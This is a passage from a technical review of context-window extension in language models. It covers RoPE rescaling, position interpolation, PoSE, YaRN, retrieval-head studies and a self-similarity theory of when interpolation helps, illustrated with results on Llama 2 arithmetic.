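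In early experiments, Xiong and colleagues also found that Llama 2 with its original RoPE base couldn't use text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long sequences. They then trained several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens each, in sequences of 32,768. Only the version with its base raised from 10,000 to 500,000 could repeat the first sentence of a text at the full length. The version with position interpolation found every passkey but did worse on the first-sentence test, and the version with unchanged RoPE failed both tests. By the estimate used earlier for Code Llama, a base of 500,000 keeps the slow pairs within their trained arcs up to about 68,000 tokens.

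This resembles Chen and colleagues' result with the unscaled LLaMA, but after about 15 times as much training. Xiong and colleagues explain this by saying that the original RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens. If so, it would hinder a new retrieval mechanism as much as an existing one. The experiment shows that rescaling is necessary, but not that retrieval existed beforehand.

### Retrieval after 500 million tokens

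Fu and colleagues raised RoPE's base and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sequences of 80,000 tokens and the 13-billion-parameter version on sequences of 64,000. Their data came from SlimPajama, which is mostly web text. Very long documents tend to be books or code, so adding more of them would also change the subject matter. To avoid this, they kept each source's share fixed and raised the proportion of texts longer than 4,000 tokens within each source from about 30% to 70%. Training on 5 billion tokens took five days on eight A100 GPUs.

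On needle tests of up to 128,000 tokens, the smaller model scored 88.0 and the larger one 90.0. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, scored 87.1, and a version of Mistral 7B extended with YaRN scored 57.4. Fu and colleagues suspect that the YaRN model did poorly because its long-text training used only books. But that model had a different base model and a different remapping, so the 30-point gap can't be attributed to the data alone, and it isn't evidence against YaRN's frequencies.

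They also tracked the smaller model's retrieval as training continued. After 500 million to 1 billion tokens, it retrieved needles fairly well up to 80,000 tokens but not beyond. After 5 billion, it also did well between 80,000 and 128,000. At 10 billion, it began to do worse beyond 80,000 tokens, possibly because it was overfitting to the training length.

The first 500 million tokens are only about 6,000 sequences, or 0.025% of the two trillion tokens in Llama 2's pretraining. This speed is the paper's best evidence for unlocking. Fu and colleagues also argue that, because they never trained the model to retrieve, it probably had the ability already. That argument is weaker because predicting the next token in a long document rewards retrieval indirectly. For instance, a model can better predict a character's surname if it can retrieve it from 50,000 tokens earlier.

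Their results start at 100 million tokens of further training, so they don't show how much the new RoPE base restored on its own. SelfExtend's frozen-weight tests partly fill this gap, since retrieval worked at about three times the trained length without further training.

### Why the share of long documents matters

The main difficulty for the unlocking view is that the data mix matters. Fu and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 2 on SlimPajama in its original proportions, again in 80,000-token sequences. The two copies had very similar losses, differing on tokens beyond the first 4,000 by about 0.01 or less on most sources and by 0.04 on Wikipedia. Yet the copy trained on the original mix did badly on the needle test. Both copies were trained on every distance up to 80,000 tokens, so if unfamiliar positions were the only obstacle, both should have learned to retrieve.

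The losses are similar because few tokens depend on distant text. Retrieval may differ because Fu and colleagues filled each sequence by joining documents together. With the original mix, text 50,000 tokens back usually comes from an unrelated document, so attending to it doesn't help predict the next token, and training may reduce how much heads attend that far back. With more long documents, distant text is useful more often.

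This would reconcile the result with unlocking, since a head that can already retrieve may still need training on documents where distant text is useful before it attends that far back. But a head learning to retrieve for the first time would need such documents too, so the effect of the data mix can't settle the dispute. It does rule out the simplest form of the unlocking view, in which training only adapts the model to the new positions.

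Xiong and colleagues got a different result when they varied the amount of long text. The table shows how much each version of their 7-billion-parameter model improved on the original Llama 2, with prompts of up to 16,384 tokens:

| Training data | NarrativeQA | Qasper | QuALITY | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's original mix | 18% | 38% | 60% | 45% |
| Most long texts removed | 19% | 39% | 67% | 37% |
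| Long texts upsampled | 22% | 37% | 65% | 43% |

Removing most of the long texts slightly improved three of the four scores, and adding more had no consistent effect. The prompts were much shorter than Fu's, which may explain part of the disagreement. The amount of training may also matter. If these runs used 80 billion tokens, like the comparison of position encodings, a 5% share would still include 4 billion tokens of long text, nearly as much as Fu's whole budget.

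### PoSE: long distances in short texts

Training on long sequences exposes a model to new positions and long texts at the same time. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by giving large position numbers to tokens in short texts. Each training example for LLaMA 7B has 2,048 tokens, the model's original training length, and a random cut divides it into two chunks. The first chunk keeps its normal positions. The positions in the second chunk all increase by the same random amount, between 0 and the target length minus 2,048.

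If the first chunk has 800 tokens and u is 9,000, it occupies positions 0 to 799 and the second chunk occupies 9,800 to 11,047, so tokens in different chunks are between 9,001 and 11,047 positions apart. The cut and the skip change with every example, so training covers distances across the whole target window. Zhu and colleagues then apply position interpolation or another remapping as usual.

The model processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time during its 1,000 training steps, each with 64 examples, for a total of 131 million tokens. With position interpolation, it found at least 90% of passkeys throughout a window of 16,384 or 32,768 tokens, about as many as a model trained on full-length sequences. Since this training included no searching of long texts, it must mainly have adapted the model to the new positions. This is strong evidence that the training unlocked an existing ability, at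 least for a task as easy as finding a passkey.

Zhu and colleagues also tested passkey retrieval with position interpolation and no training, which Chen and colleagues had not done. Accuracy fell rapidly to zero beyond 2,048 tokens. This failure isn't good evidence that the ability was missing, because interpolation alone damages the model even at short lengths. At s = 8, it raised perplexity on government reports from 4.7 to 43.8 with only 2,048 tokens of context.

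The table gives perplexity on the same reports with 16,384 tokens of context:

| Remapping | No training | PoSE | Full-length training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 54.3 | 4.60 | 4.59 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 550 | 7.24 | 7.24 |
| YaRN | 5.83 | 4.55 | 4.53 |

Training on real 16,384-token sequences gives almost no improvement over training on short texts with skipped positions. YaRN needs the least training, as it did in Peng and colleagues' tests.

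Neighboring tokens still need consecutive positions. An older method, RandPos, skips positions at random throughout the text, and its perplexity was 15 at 16,384 tokens and above 90 for a model with a 32,768-token target. Models trained with it couldn't find passkeys beyond 2,048 tokens.

The choice of text for the two chunks had little effect on perplexity. By default, the second chunk comes from a random later point in the same document, which gave a perplexity of 4.60 at 16,384 tokens. Zhu and colleagues also tried continuous text, where two adjacent words can end up thousands of positions apart (4.68), and text with a real gap as long as the skip in positions (4.60). They report passkey scores only for the default, so these results don't show whether the other choices teach retrieval equally well.

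In all three cases, the chunks come from the same document, so tokens at large distances are often relevant to each other. How well a model learns to retrieve distant information may depend on how often attending across a large distance helps prediction, regardless of the text's actual length. This could explain why LLaMA learned to find passkeys from short texts, while Llama 2 learned little about finding needles from 80,000-token sequences in the original data mix. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the needle tests covered much longer texts.

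The PoSE results also help explain why Chen and colleagues' models got worse on short texts. LLaMA originally scored 75.1 on BoolQ. After position interpolation to 16,384 tokens, it scored 74.5 with PoSE training and 71.0 with full-length training. Positions were equally crowded in both extended models, so crowding can't explain the whole drop.

### Long-text training with frozen attention matrices

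PoSE can change every weight in the model, so it doesn't show which parts need to change. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) pretrained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then trained them on another 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. In one version of this second stage, every weight could change. In the other, they froze the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, in every attention layer.

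These matrices hold 16.6% of the parameters. Training could still change everything else, including the token embeddings, the output layer, the feed-forward layers that process each token between attention steps, and the normalization settings that scale queries and keys. It could therefore still change how the heads attend, by altering their inputs and the sharpness of their attention.

The study compares heads of three sizes, with three training runs for each. The table gives average scores on 13 RULER tasks at lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens:

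| Coordinates per head | Pretrained model | Sharpened attention, no training | Trained, attention matrices frozen | Trained, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 17.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 41.2 |

Freezing the matrices lowered retrieval scores by about two points but preserved 82% to 90% of the improvement from long-text training. So the matrices learned from 4,096-token sequences were nearly good enough for much longer texts. The drop was small but fairly consistent, with full training doing better in eight of the nine runs. Full training also ended with slightly higher training loss in all three designs, even though it gave better retrieval on average.

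The sharpened models had no further training at all. Tokui and colleagues multiplied the query at position p by

ln(4,000 + p) / ln(4,000),

which rises from 1 at the start of the text to about 1.5 at position 262,144. For the narrowest heads, this simple change helped as much as 8 billion tokens of training with frozen attention matrices. Wider heads gained another four to seven points from that training, so it must have done more than sharpen attention in those models.

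This experiment involved long-text training without RoPE rescaling. In the layers that attend to the whole text, the slowest pair completes a turn about every 544 tokens. Every pair therefore passes through all its angles many times during pretraining, and longer texts introduce no unfamiliar angles. Freezing the same matrices in Llama 2 after a change of base might lower performance by more than two points. The feed-forward layers could also have learned new computations, so the result shows only that most of the gain doesn't require new attention matrices.

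### Gains beyond 5 billion tokens

Fu and colleagues found that needle retrieval stopped improving after about 5 billion tokens, but other measures improve for much longer. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes extending the context window of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion parameters, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model's needle score was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens of training. Its perplexity on the correct answers kept falling until 150 billion, so it was still assigning higher probability to answers it already got right. On harder questions from RULER, its scores after a little fine-tuning rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion tokens.

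A perfect needle score therefore doesn't mean that training has nothing left to teach. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, measured this more systematically in 109 training runs with small models. They used P, the perplexity on only those tokens that depend on distant text, and fitted the formula

ln P = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^(β_s) + B_l/D_l^(β_l) + C,

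where N is the model's size, D_s the number of tokens in short-text pretraining, D_l the number in long-text training, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula predicted the results of larger models to within 2% on average.

In this formula, both kinds of training improve the use of distant text. The contribution of D_s supports Fu's view that much of this ability comes from short-text pretraining, although some of that contribution must reflect a better command of language in general. The contribution of D_l shrinks only gradually. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, long-context performance was still improving after about 100 billion tokens of long-text training. Unlocking can explain the rapid recovery of simple retrieval, but this slow improvement looks more like ordinary learning.

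The budget of 1 to 5 billion tokens may also depend on the model's design. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, pretrained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens and extended them all with the same 10 billion tokens of long text. Scores on HELMET, a long-text benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. Researchers have developed most extension methods on Llama models, so the results may make unlocking long-context ability look easier than it is for other designs.

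Much of this variation came from choices about attention, such as normalizing queries and keys or sharing keys and values between heads. By comparison, pretraining on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 lowered scores by only one or two points. This fits the idea that a model can learn most of what it needs from short sequences. But a poor design could hinder learning during both pretraining and extension, so the comparison doesn't show at which stage the weaker models fell behind.

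Developers now often train well beyond Fu's budget. *Instella* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that reached 128,000 tokens after two training stages of 20 billion tokens each. The second stage used sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, which makes the longest distances within the 128,000-token window much more common in training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an extension from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps. Its developers adjusted RoPE at the longer lengths and inserted questions and answers into long documents to train the model explicitly to use distant information.

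## Retrieval heads before and after context extension

Researchers have identified the attention heads that copy a hidden fact from the input to the output, and checked whether the same heads do this before and after context extension. They did this to learn whether further training adjusts existing heads or builds new ones.

### Finding the heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the standard method. They run a needle test and, each time the model generates a token, check which earlier token each head attends to most. If that token lies in the needle and matches the one the model is generating, the head has copied it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies:

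retrieval score = |g| / |k|,

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of those tokens that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions at each length. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. Although this threshold is low, only 3% to 6% of heads passed it, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. In the version of Llama 2 7B that Fu and colleagues extended to 80,000 tokens, about 33 of the 1,024 heads pass. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), a copy of the code's documentation, lists the strongest heads. Head 19 in layer 16 scores 0.94, and the tenth-best head scores 0.40.

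To test whether the model needs these heads, Wu, Wang and colleagues masked them, meaning they switched them off. In the conference version of the paper (2025), masking the top 20 heads of the extended Llama 2 lowered its needle score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked. Masking the top 50 brought the score below 50 in all three models tested, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. The effect also appears on more realistic questions about news articles. Mistral 7B's score fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100, but stayed above 55 with random heads masked.

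Retrieval heads matter in short texts too. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, masked 87 of them in OLMo-2 7B, and accuracy on texts of up to 4,096 tokens fell from 100% to zero. Masking 58 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 7B lowered accuracy to 58%. Masking random heads had no effect in either model.

### Llama 2 before and after extension

Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of all the heads in the original Llama 2 7B with those in the 80,000-token version and found a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.87 between Qwen1.5 14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a larger model derived from it. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.04 between models from different families.

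The near-zero correlations between families are only a baseline, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 19 in Llama to match head 19 in Qwen. Chat training is a more informative comparison. Extending Llama 2's window nearly twentyfold changed the pattern of its retrieval heads only slightly more than chat training changed Qwen's. This is good evidence that mostly the same heads do the copying before and after extension, though it comes from a single extended model.

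Even with a correlation of 0.84, individual heads could have become much stronger or weaker. The correlation also doesn't measure changes that affect all heads equally. If training doubled every head's score, the correlation would be 1.

The length of the texts used for the original model is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues describe the same test of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens for every model. They mention no shorter range or rescaled positions for the original Llama 2, which was trained on lengths up to 4,096. If the 20 test lengths were evenly spaced, only two fit within that limit. Beyond it, the unscaled model breaks down, and a head gets credit only when the model generates the right token, so hardly any head could average more than 0.1. Yet the paper's maps of the two models show similar patterns of strong heads, so the researchers probably used shorter texts or rescaled positions for the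 original. The code's documentation suggests a 5,000-token limit as a shortcut.

If the texts were short, the result means the heads that copy at short lengths before extension are largely the ones that copy at long lengths afterwards. The intact-mechanism explanation predicts this, but the comparison doesn't show that the original heads could already copy over long distances.

### Following the same heads through training

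Liang and colleagues tracked retrieval heads while they extended Hunyuan-A13B from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Of the 30 highest-scoring heads at the start, 24 were still in the top 30 after 20 billion tokens of training. Two unrelated top-30 lists would share about one head on average. In each later stage of training, 28 or 29 of the top 30 stayed the same, while scores and the number of retrieval heads increased. Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, and that later training strengthens them.

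The largest change came in the first stage, when the model was also adapting to an increase in the RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million. The rescaling, the training or both could have caused the change. The extension was only twofold, and the original model already handled fairly long texts.

Tokui and colleagues made a much larger jump, from sequences of 4,096 tokens to 262,144. They counted retrieval heads in their small models before and after this training, with the attention matrices either free to change or frozen. The table adds up the counts from three runs of each design:

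| Coordinates per head | Before long-text training | After, all weights trained | Present both before and after | After, attention matrices frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 256 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| 512 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 17 |

The pretrained models had 52 retrieval heads, and 51 of them were among the 65 heads that passed the threshold after full training. Freezing the matrices made little difference to which heads passed, since 60 of those 65 also passed in the frozen versions.

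These results support reuse more directly than a correlation does because they come from tracking individual heads. However, they don't cover RoPE rescaling, which these models didn't need. Tokui and colleagues also sharpened attention when measuring the pretrained models but not the trained ones, and this could affect which heads qualify as retrieval heads.

### What a retrieval score leaves out

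A retrieval score measures where a head attends, but not what causes it to attend there. In Tokui and colleagues' models with 128 coordinates per head, at least nine heads newly passed the threshold even though their attention matrices were frozen. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that a head's own matrices have learned a new computation.

Conversely, a model can improve while its retrieval scores stay flat. Qiao and colleagues followed ten retrieval heads in a 1.2-billion-parameter model during training on 32,000-token sequences. The heads' average retrieval score rose quickly, then leveled off after about 25 billion tokens, but the model's RULER score kept rising until training ended at about 100 billion. Over the whole run, the model's score on a task with several simultaneous questions rose from 19 to 45. Some of the later improvement must come from changes that the retrieval score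 doesn't measure, perhaps in how the model forms its queries or uses the copied tokens.

Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the detection method. Bayram compared a quick method, which checks attention only at the point where the answer begins, with a stricter one that follows attention from each answer token back to the needle. Of the heads that either method found, both methods found 47% in OLMo-2 and only 22% in Qwen2.5. A comparison before and after extension is therefore meaningful only if it uses the same method both times.

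### How the heads find a needle

Bayram also tested which RoPE coordinates retrieval heads rely on. In the 30 strongest heads of OLMo-2, zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 coordinates lowered accuracy from 100% to 18% on 4,096-token texts, while zeroing 32 random coordinates lowered it to 98%. Zeroing only 16 coordinates lowered accuracy to 89% when they were the slowest and had no effect when they were the fastest. Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates in other heads of the same layers also had no effect. The slow coordinates mattered in all five models Bayram tested this way.

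OLMo-2 has a RoPE base of 500,000, so its 16 slowest dimension pairs rotate by less than 13 degrees over 4,096 tokens. The heads probably use these pairs to match the content of the question with that of the needle.

If so, this would help explain why retrieval still works when YaRN slows these pairs and when SelfExtend approximates distances. Bayram didn't test rescaled models, so the link is an inference.

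### Attention patterns after rescaling

Zhong and colleagues studied attention as a whole rather than retrieval heads specifically. At 8,000 tokens, position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN each brought Llama 2's average attention pattern back close to its pattern at 2,000 tokens. Rescaling also made the pattern more like that of Llama 3, which was trained on 8,000-token texts.

This supports the idea that rescaling returns attention to a familiar state. But the average covers every head in every layer, and only a few percent are retrieval heads, so those heads could be failing even when the average looks normal.

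Zhong and colleagues used entropy to measure how spread out attention was in their needle tests. Entropy is ln N if attention is spread evenly over N tokens and zero if it all goes to one. Failed tests had higher entropy than successful tests of the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on 32,000-token texts with NTK-aware scaling lowered the entropy and greatly improved retrieval, while the same amount of training on 4,000-token texts barely changed the entropy.

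It isn't clear whether diffuse attention makes a head miss the needle or results from the head finding no good match. Wu and colleagues found that when models invented an answer, the retrieval heads instead concentrated most of their attention on the first token, an attention sink. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding, since they didn't measure retrieval heads separately. Sharp attention also isn't sufficient for good performance. Tokui and colleagues' models with 256 and 512 coordinates per head had similar attention entropy after training, but their RULER scores differed by nearly six points.

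Liang and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant text more directly. They kept the needle 16,000 tokens from the question and added increasing amounts of text before it. Without long-text training, Hunyuan-A13B's confidence in the correct answer fell as text was added, but after training it hardly changed. Since the needle stayed at the same distance from the question, the added tokens must have caused the drop, either by competing for attention or because the farthest ones were at unfamiliar distances.

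### Different heads for different tokens

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses a lot of variation. They recorded which heads copied each token of the answer in needle tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active for a typical token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. The active set often changed substantially from one token to the next.

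Lin and colleagues emphasize how little these sets overlap with the 20 heads that score highest on average. Their measure divides the number of shared heads by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets, which gives 0.35 for Llama 3.1. But even if all 13 active heads were among the top 20, the result would be only 0.65. Their reported averages imply that about two thirds of the active heads are in the top 20, and the proportion is similar in the other four models they tested. The fixed list is incomplete, but the heads on it still do most of the copying.

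They also masked the heads that were active for each token, which damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number from the fixed list. Some of this difference comes from the test's design, because they chose the heads that had just pointed to the right token. When they masked 20 active heads at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Other heads, including some from the fixed list, began copying in their place but couldn't make up for the loss.

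Llama 2 could have similar average scores for each head before and after extension and still use different heads for the same token. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the active heads token by token on the same text. Lin and colleagues did not compare models before and after extension.

### Swapping parts between the two models

Comparing scores can show that the same heads are active in both models, but not that they perform the same computation. A stronger test would be to transfer part of one model into the other and check whether it still works. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) did this for another kind of training. It gave Llama 7B and two fine-tuned versions the same text, in a task that involves keeping track of objects, and replaced the outputs of selected heads in the original with those from a fine-tuned version. Replacing the outputs of one group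 of heads was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned models' performance.

No published study appears to have inserted retrieval-head outputs from a context-extended model into the original model. Researchers could try this with Llama 2, using a 16,000-token needle test that the 80,000-token version passes but the original fails even with its RoPE base raised. If the original answered correctly with the inserted outputs, its later layers must already have been able to use them.

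This wouldn't show whether training had changed the heads themselves, because their outputs also depend on earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding where a signal flows in a model from finding which weights produce it. To test this, researchers could restore the retrieval heads' original matrices in the extended model. If the model still found distant needles, the pretrained matrices would be sufficient for retrieving them. Restoring the original matrices of the same number of random heads would provide a control.

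Tokui and colleagues' training with frozen attention matrices is the closest existing experiment to a direct swap, which would give the rest of the model no chance to adapt. In their experiment, the rest of the model had 8 billion tokens of training to adapt to the frozen matrices.

A failed swap would also be hard to interpret. Training can change the format of the signals that pass between layers, so a working head might fail in the other model because its inputs look different. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that combining parts of two models in this way can produce behavior unlike that of either model. In one experiment, inserting a fine-tuned model's internal states into the original model lowered the original model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04.

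A swap would also need to include enough heads. When Bayram zeroed slow coordinates in 31% of Mistral 7B's retrieval heads, accuracy fell by half a percentage point, but zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 69 points. Swapping only the ten or twenty strongest heads could therefore show no effect even if retrieval heads account for most of the difference between the two models.

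## Arithmetic and copying: where position interpolation fails

Position interpolation restores much of a model's performance on ordinary long text, especially after a little training. But with frozen weights, it makes the model much worse at arithmetic, even at lengths the model handled well before. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie offer a theory of when dividing every position by s should help, based on whether the distances that matter to a task grow with the length of the text. The theory also suggests a way to tell whether the remapping or a missing computation caused a failure.

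### Slower rotation gives more range and less detail

A RoPE pair with frequency θ represents a distance of r tokens by the angle θr. Wu and colleagues measure how well the pair separates that distance from zero by its positional contrast,

1 − cos(θr).

The contrast is 0 at distance zero, rises to 2 when the pair has made half a turn, and then falls again. Up to half a turn, a larger distance always means a larger contrast. The distance at which this stops being true is the frequency's field:

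F(θ) = π/θ.

Fine detail depends on a second quantity, the resolution length. This is the shortest distance at which the contrast reaches a chosen threshold τ:

Δ(θ) = arccos(1 − τ)/θ.

Both are inversely proportional to θ. Position interpolation divides θ by s, so it makes the field s times wider and the resolution s times coarser. Here is the effect on two pairs of a LLaMA-style head, in tokens, with s = 4 and τ = 0.5:

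| Pair | Field before | Field after | Resolution length before | Resolution length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 32 | 314 | 1,257 | 105 | 419 |

Before interpolation, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns enough between adjacent tokens to distinguish their positions. Afterwards, tokens must be about four positions apart to produce the same contrast.

Whether this matters depends on the task. Wu and colleagues describe a task by the distances at which relevant information lies, with a weight for each distance, and call the largest of these distances the width W. They score a frequency by its average contrast over the relevant distances,

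U(θ, W) = ∫ [1 − cos(θr)] dP_W(r),

where P_W is the distribution of relevant distances. Among frequencies whose field covers the whole width, the fastest is the best. The derivative of U with respect to θ is the average of r·sin(θr), which is positive as long as θr stays between 0 and π. The contrast therefore keeps improving as the frequency rises, until the field has shrunk to exactly W. This gives a best frequency of π/W, so tasks with short relevant distances favor fast pairs and tasks with long ones favor slow pairs.

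The test used sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers, divided into blocks. The numbers in each block shared a hidden value of +1 or −1. As the block length B grew from 32 to 2,048, a small attention network came to rely on slower frequencies, and the average frequency fitted 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B.

The fit is impressive, but the test is odd because the network always had to recall the number 16 places back, whatever the block length. The frequencies followed the distance over which the numbers resembled each other, a looser notion of relevance than the theory's. Perhaps the network, which trained for only 200 steps, learned to average over the block instead of recalling the exact number.

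A second test used artificial school math problems that took 2, 5 or 10 operations to solve. Problems with more operations are longer, and the facts needed for a solution lie further back. Transformers with 12 layers relied on slower frequencies when they trained on the longer problems, as the theory predicts.

### The self-similarity condition

Position interpolation should work when a longer text is a stretched version of a shorter one. Wu and colleagues call a task self-similar if making the text s times longer multiplies every relevant distance by s and leaves the weights of those distances unchanged. Under this condition, the slowed frequency is exactly as useful in the long text as the original frequency was in the short one:

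U(θ/s, sW) = U(θ, W).

The proof is a single substitution. Each relevant distance r in the long text equals s·u, where u is a relevant distance in the short one, so

U(θ/s, sW) = ∫ [1 − cos((θ/s)·s·u)] dP_W(u) = ∫ [1 − cos(θu)] dP_W(u) = U(θ, W).

The two factors of s cancel. The best frequency for the longer text is π/(sW), which is also what position interpolation makes of π/W.

The same cancellation applies to the full attention score. If two tokens keep their content but move s times further apart, the relative angle for each pair of dimensions in the head stays the same, and so does the score. A head that worked in the short text therefore gives the right token the same score in the long one. In this case, position interpolation reuses a mechanism from training without adding to it.

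But the theorem doesn't account for competing tokens. When a text is four times as long, position interpolation with s = 4 places the extra tokens between the old positions. If the right token is 100 places back, it gets a distance of 25, and its neighbors get 24.75 and 25.25. Their positional signals are almost identical, so the head has to distinguish them by content. Self-similarity preserves the right token's score, but it doesn't guarantee that this score is still the highest.

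### The middle pair or a fixed offset

Wu and colleagues built a retrieval task in which position interpolation can look like either a success or a failure. Each sequence has n items, each followed by its label, and ends with a query item:

x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_n, y_n, x_query.

The network has to give the query's label. Every training sequence had 8 pairs (n = 8), and the correct label was always the fifth item's, just past the middle of the sequence. The fifth item was always 8 tokens before the query, and its label 7 tokens before. A network could learn to attend either to the middle of the sequence or to the token a fixed distance back, and tests with 8 pairs couldn't distinguish the two.

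With 16 pairs, the two rules select different items. The item just past the middle is now the ninth, 16 tokens before the query, while the item 8 tokens back is the thirteenth. Wu and colleagues ran their trained two-layer network on these longer sequences. Without remapping, it attended to the same fixed offset as before, but with position interpolation and s = 2, the same weights attended to the middle region.

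At 16 pairs, position interpolation corrects the network's answers if the task is to find the middle, but makes correct answers wrong if the task is to find the item 8 tokens back. The weights and the remapping are the same in both cases, and only the experimenter's definition of a correct answer differs.

Success under position interpolation can be misleading, just as failure can. The network's behavior without remapping shows that it had learned a fixed offset. Position interpolation made it act as if it had a procedure for finding the middle of a sequence, which it didn't. When a remapped model gives the right answer at a new length, its weights contain a computation that produces the answer from the altered positions, but that computation may not be the one an observer would infer from the model's success.

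Even the success is approximate. In training, the label was 7 tokens back. After interpolation, a distance of 7 corresponds to 14 tokens back in the longer sequence, where the token is the tenth item. The ninth item's label is 15 tokens back, at an interpolated distance of 7.5, which is half a token more than the distance the network learned. Wu and colleagues judge the result by the attention pattern, which moves to the right region, but this is a weaker standard than giving the right label every time.

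### How far natural language is self-similar

To test whether ordinary language meets the condition, Wu and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about another, at many distances in a large pretraining dataset. They couldn't stretch a text directly, so they changed the size of its tokens by using tokenizers with different vocabulary sizes. A smaller vocabulary cuts the same text into more, shorter tokens. The curves of mutual information against distance had similar shapes for all the vocabularies, falling steeply at first but remaining above zero over long distances.

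Similar curves at different token sizes are reasonable evidence that language is approximately self-similar, with much the same structure at coarse and fine scales. The range of scales is narrow, however. Going from single characters to whole words shortens an English text only about fivefold, while researchers have used position interpolation with scale factors of 16.

The test also doesn't show that distances stretch when a document gets longer. A longer document adds long-distance relations, such as a character who returns after 50 pages, but it keeps the short ones, such as an adjective next to its noun.

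In a simple model, the relevance of a token falls as 1/r with its distance r. Stretching this curve by a factor of 4 preserves its shape but makes it start at distance 4, so distances 1, 2 and 3 drop out. In a real text of 8,192 tokens that followed the 1/r rule, those three distances would account for 19% of the total relevance, or 83% if relevance fell as 1/r². A language can therefore look self-similar on a graph and still depend heavily on the short distances that position interpolation blurs.

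This would explain why position interpolation has mixed effects on language. It suits relations that spread out as a text grows but damages those that don't. The explanation also fits the success of YaRN, which slows only the frequencies used for long distances.

### Llama 2 on short arithmetic problems

Arithmetic is a harsher test because almost none of the distances that matter grow as the text gets longer. Wu and colleagues joined short problems and their correct answers into texts of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. For each problem, they randomly picked an operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or whole-number division) and two numbers of one to five digits.

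Llama 2 7B, which has a trained length of 4,096 tokens, read each text in a single pass. An answer counted as right only if the model predicted every one of its tokens correctly. The text contained the correct answers, so a mistake couldn't affect later predictions. The results were averaged over 100 texts.

With its positions unchanged, the model did well up to 4,096 tokens and failed beyond that. Position interpolation gave it some accuracy on longer texts but lowered accuracy everywhere, including the part where the original model had done well. The perplexities show the same thing. All the rows use the same frozen weights:

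| Positions | Tokens 0–2,048 | 2,048–4,096 | 4,096–8,192 | 8,192–16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.09 | 2.05 | above 100 | above 100 |
| Interpolated, s = 2 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | – |
| Interpolated, s = 4 | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

Beyond 4,096 tokens, interpolation lowers perplexity from above 100 to 4.39 or about 15, but 15 is still very poor here, so the drop alone doesn't show that the arithmetic has recovered. Wu and colleagues found that with s = 4 the perplexity on the answer tokens alone was about 16, while guessing evenly among the ten digits would give 10. The interpolated model did worse than a random guess because it often gave high probability to the wrong digit or to something other than a digit.

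No model can predict the random numbers in the problems, so the low value of 2.09 suggests that the table covers mainly the answers. If so, interpolation with s = 2 removes about 60% of the original model's advantage over guessing, measured on a logarithmic scale, and interpolation with s = 4 removes all of it.

### The comparison with ordinary language

Wu and colleagues contrast these results with Chen and colleagues' perplexities on books, which position interpolation hardly changed. For example, LLaMA's perplexity on the first 2,048 tokens fell from 7.20 to 7.13 when its window grew to 8,192 tokens. Wu and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the underlying ability survives in language but not in arithmetic.

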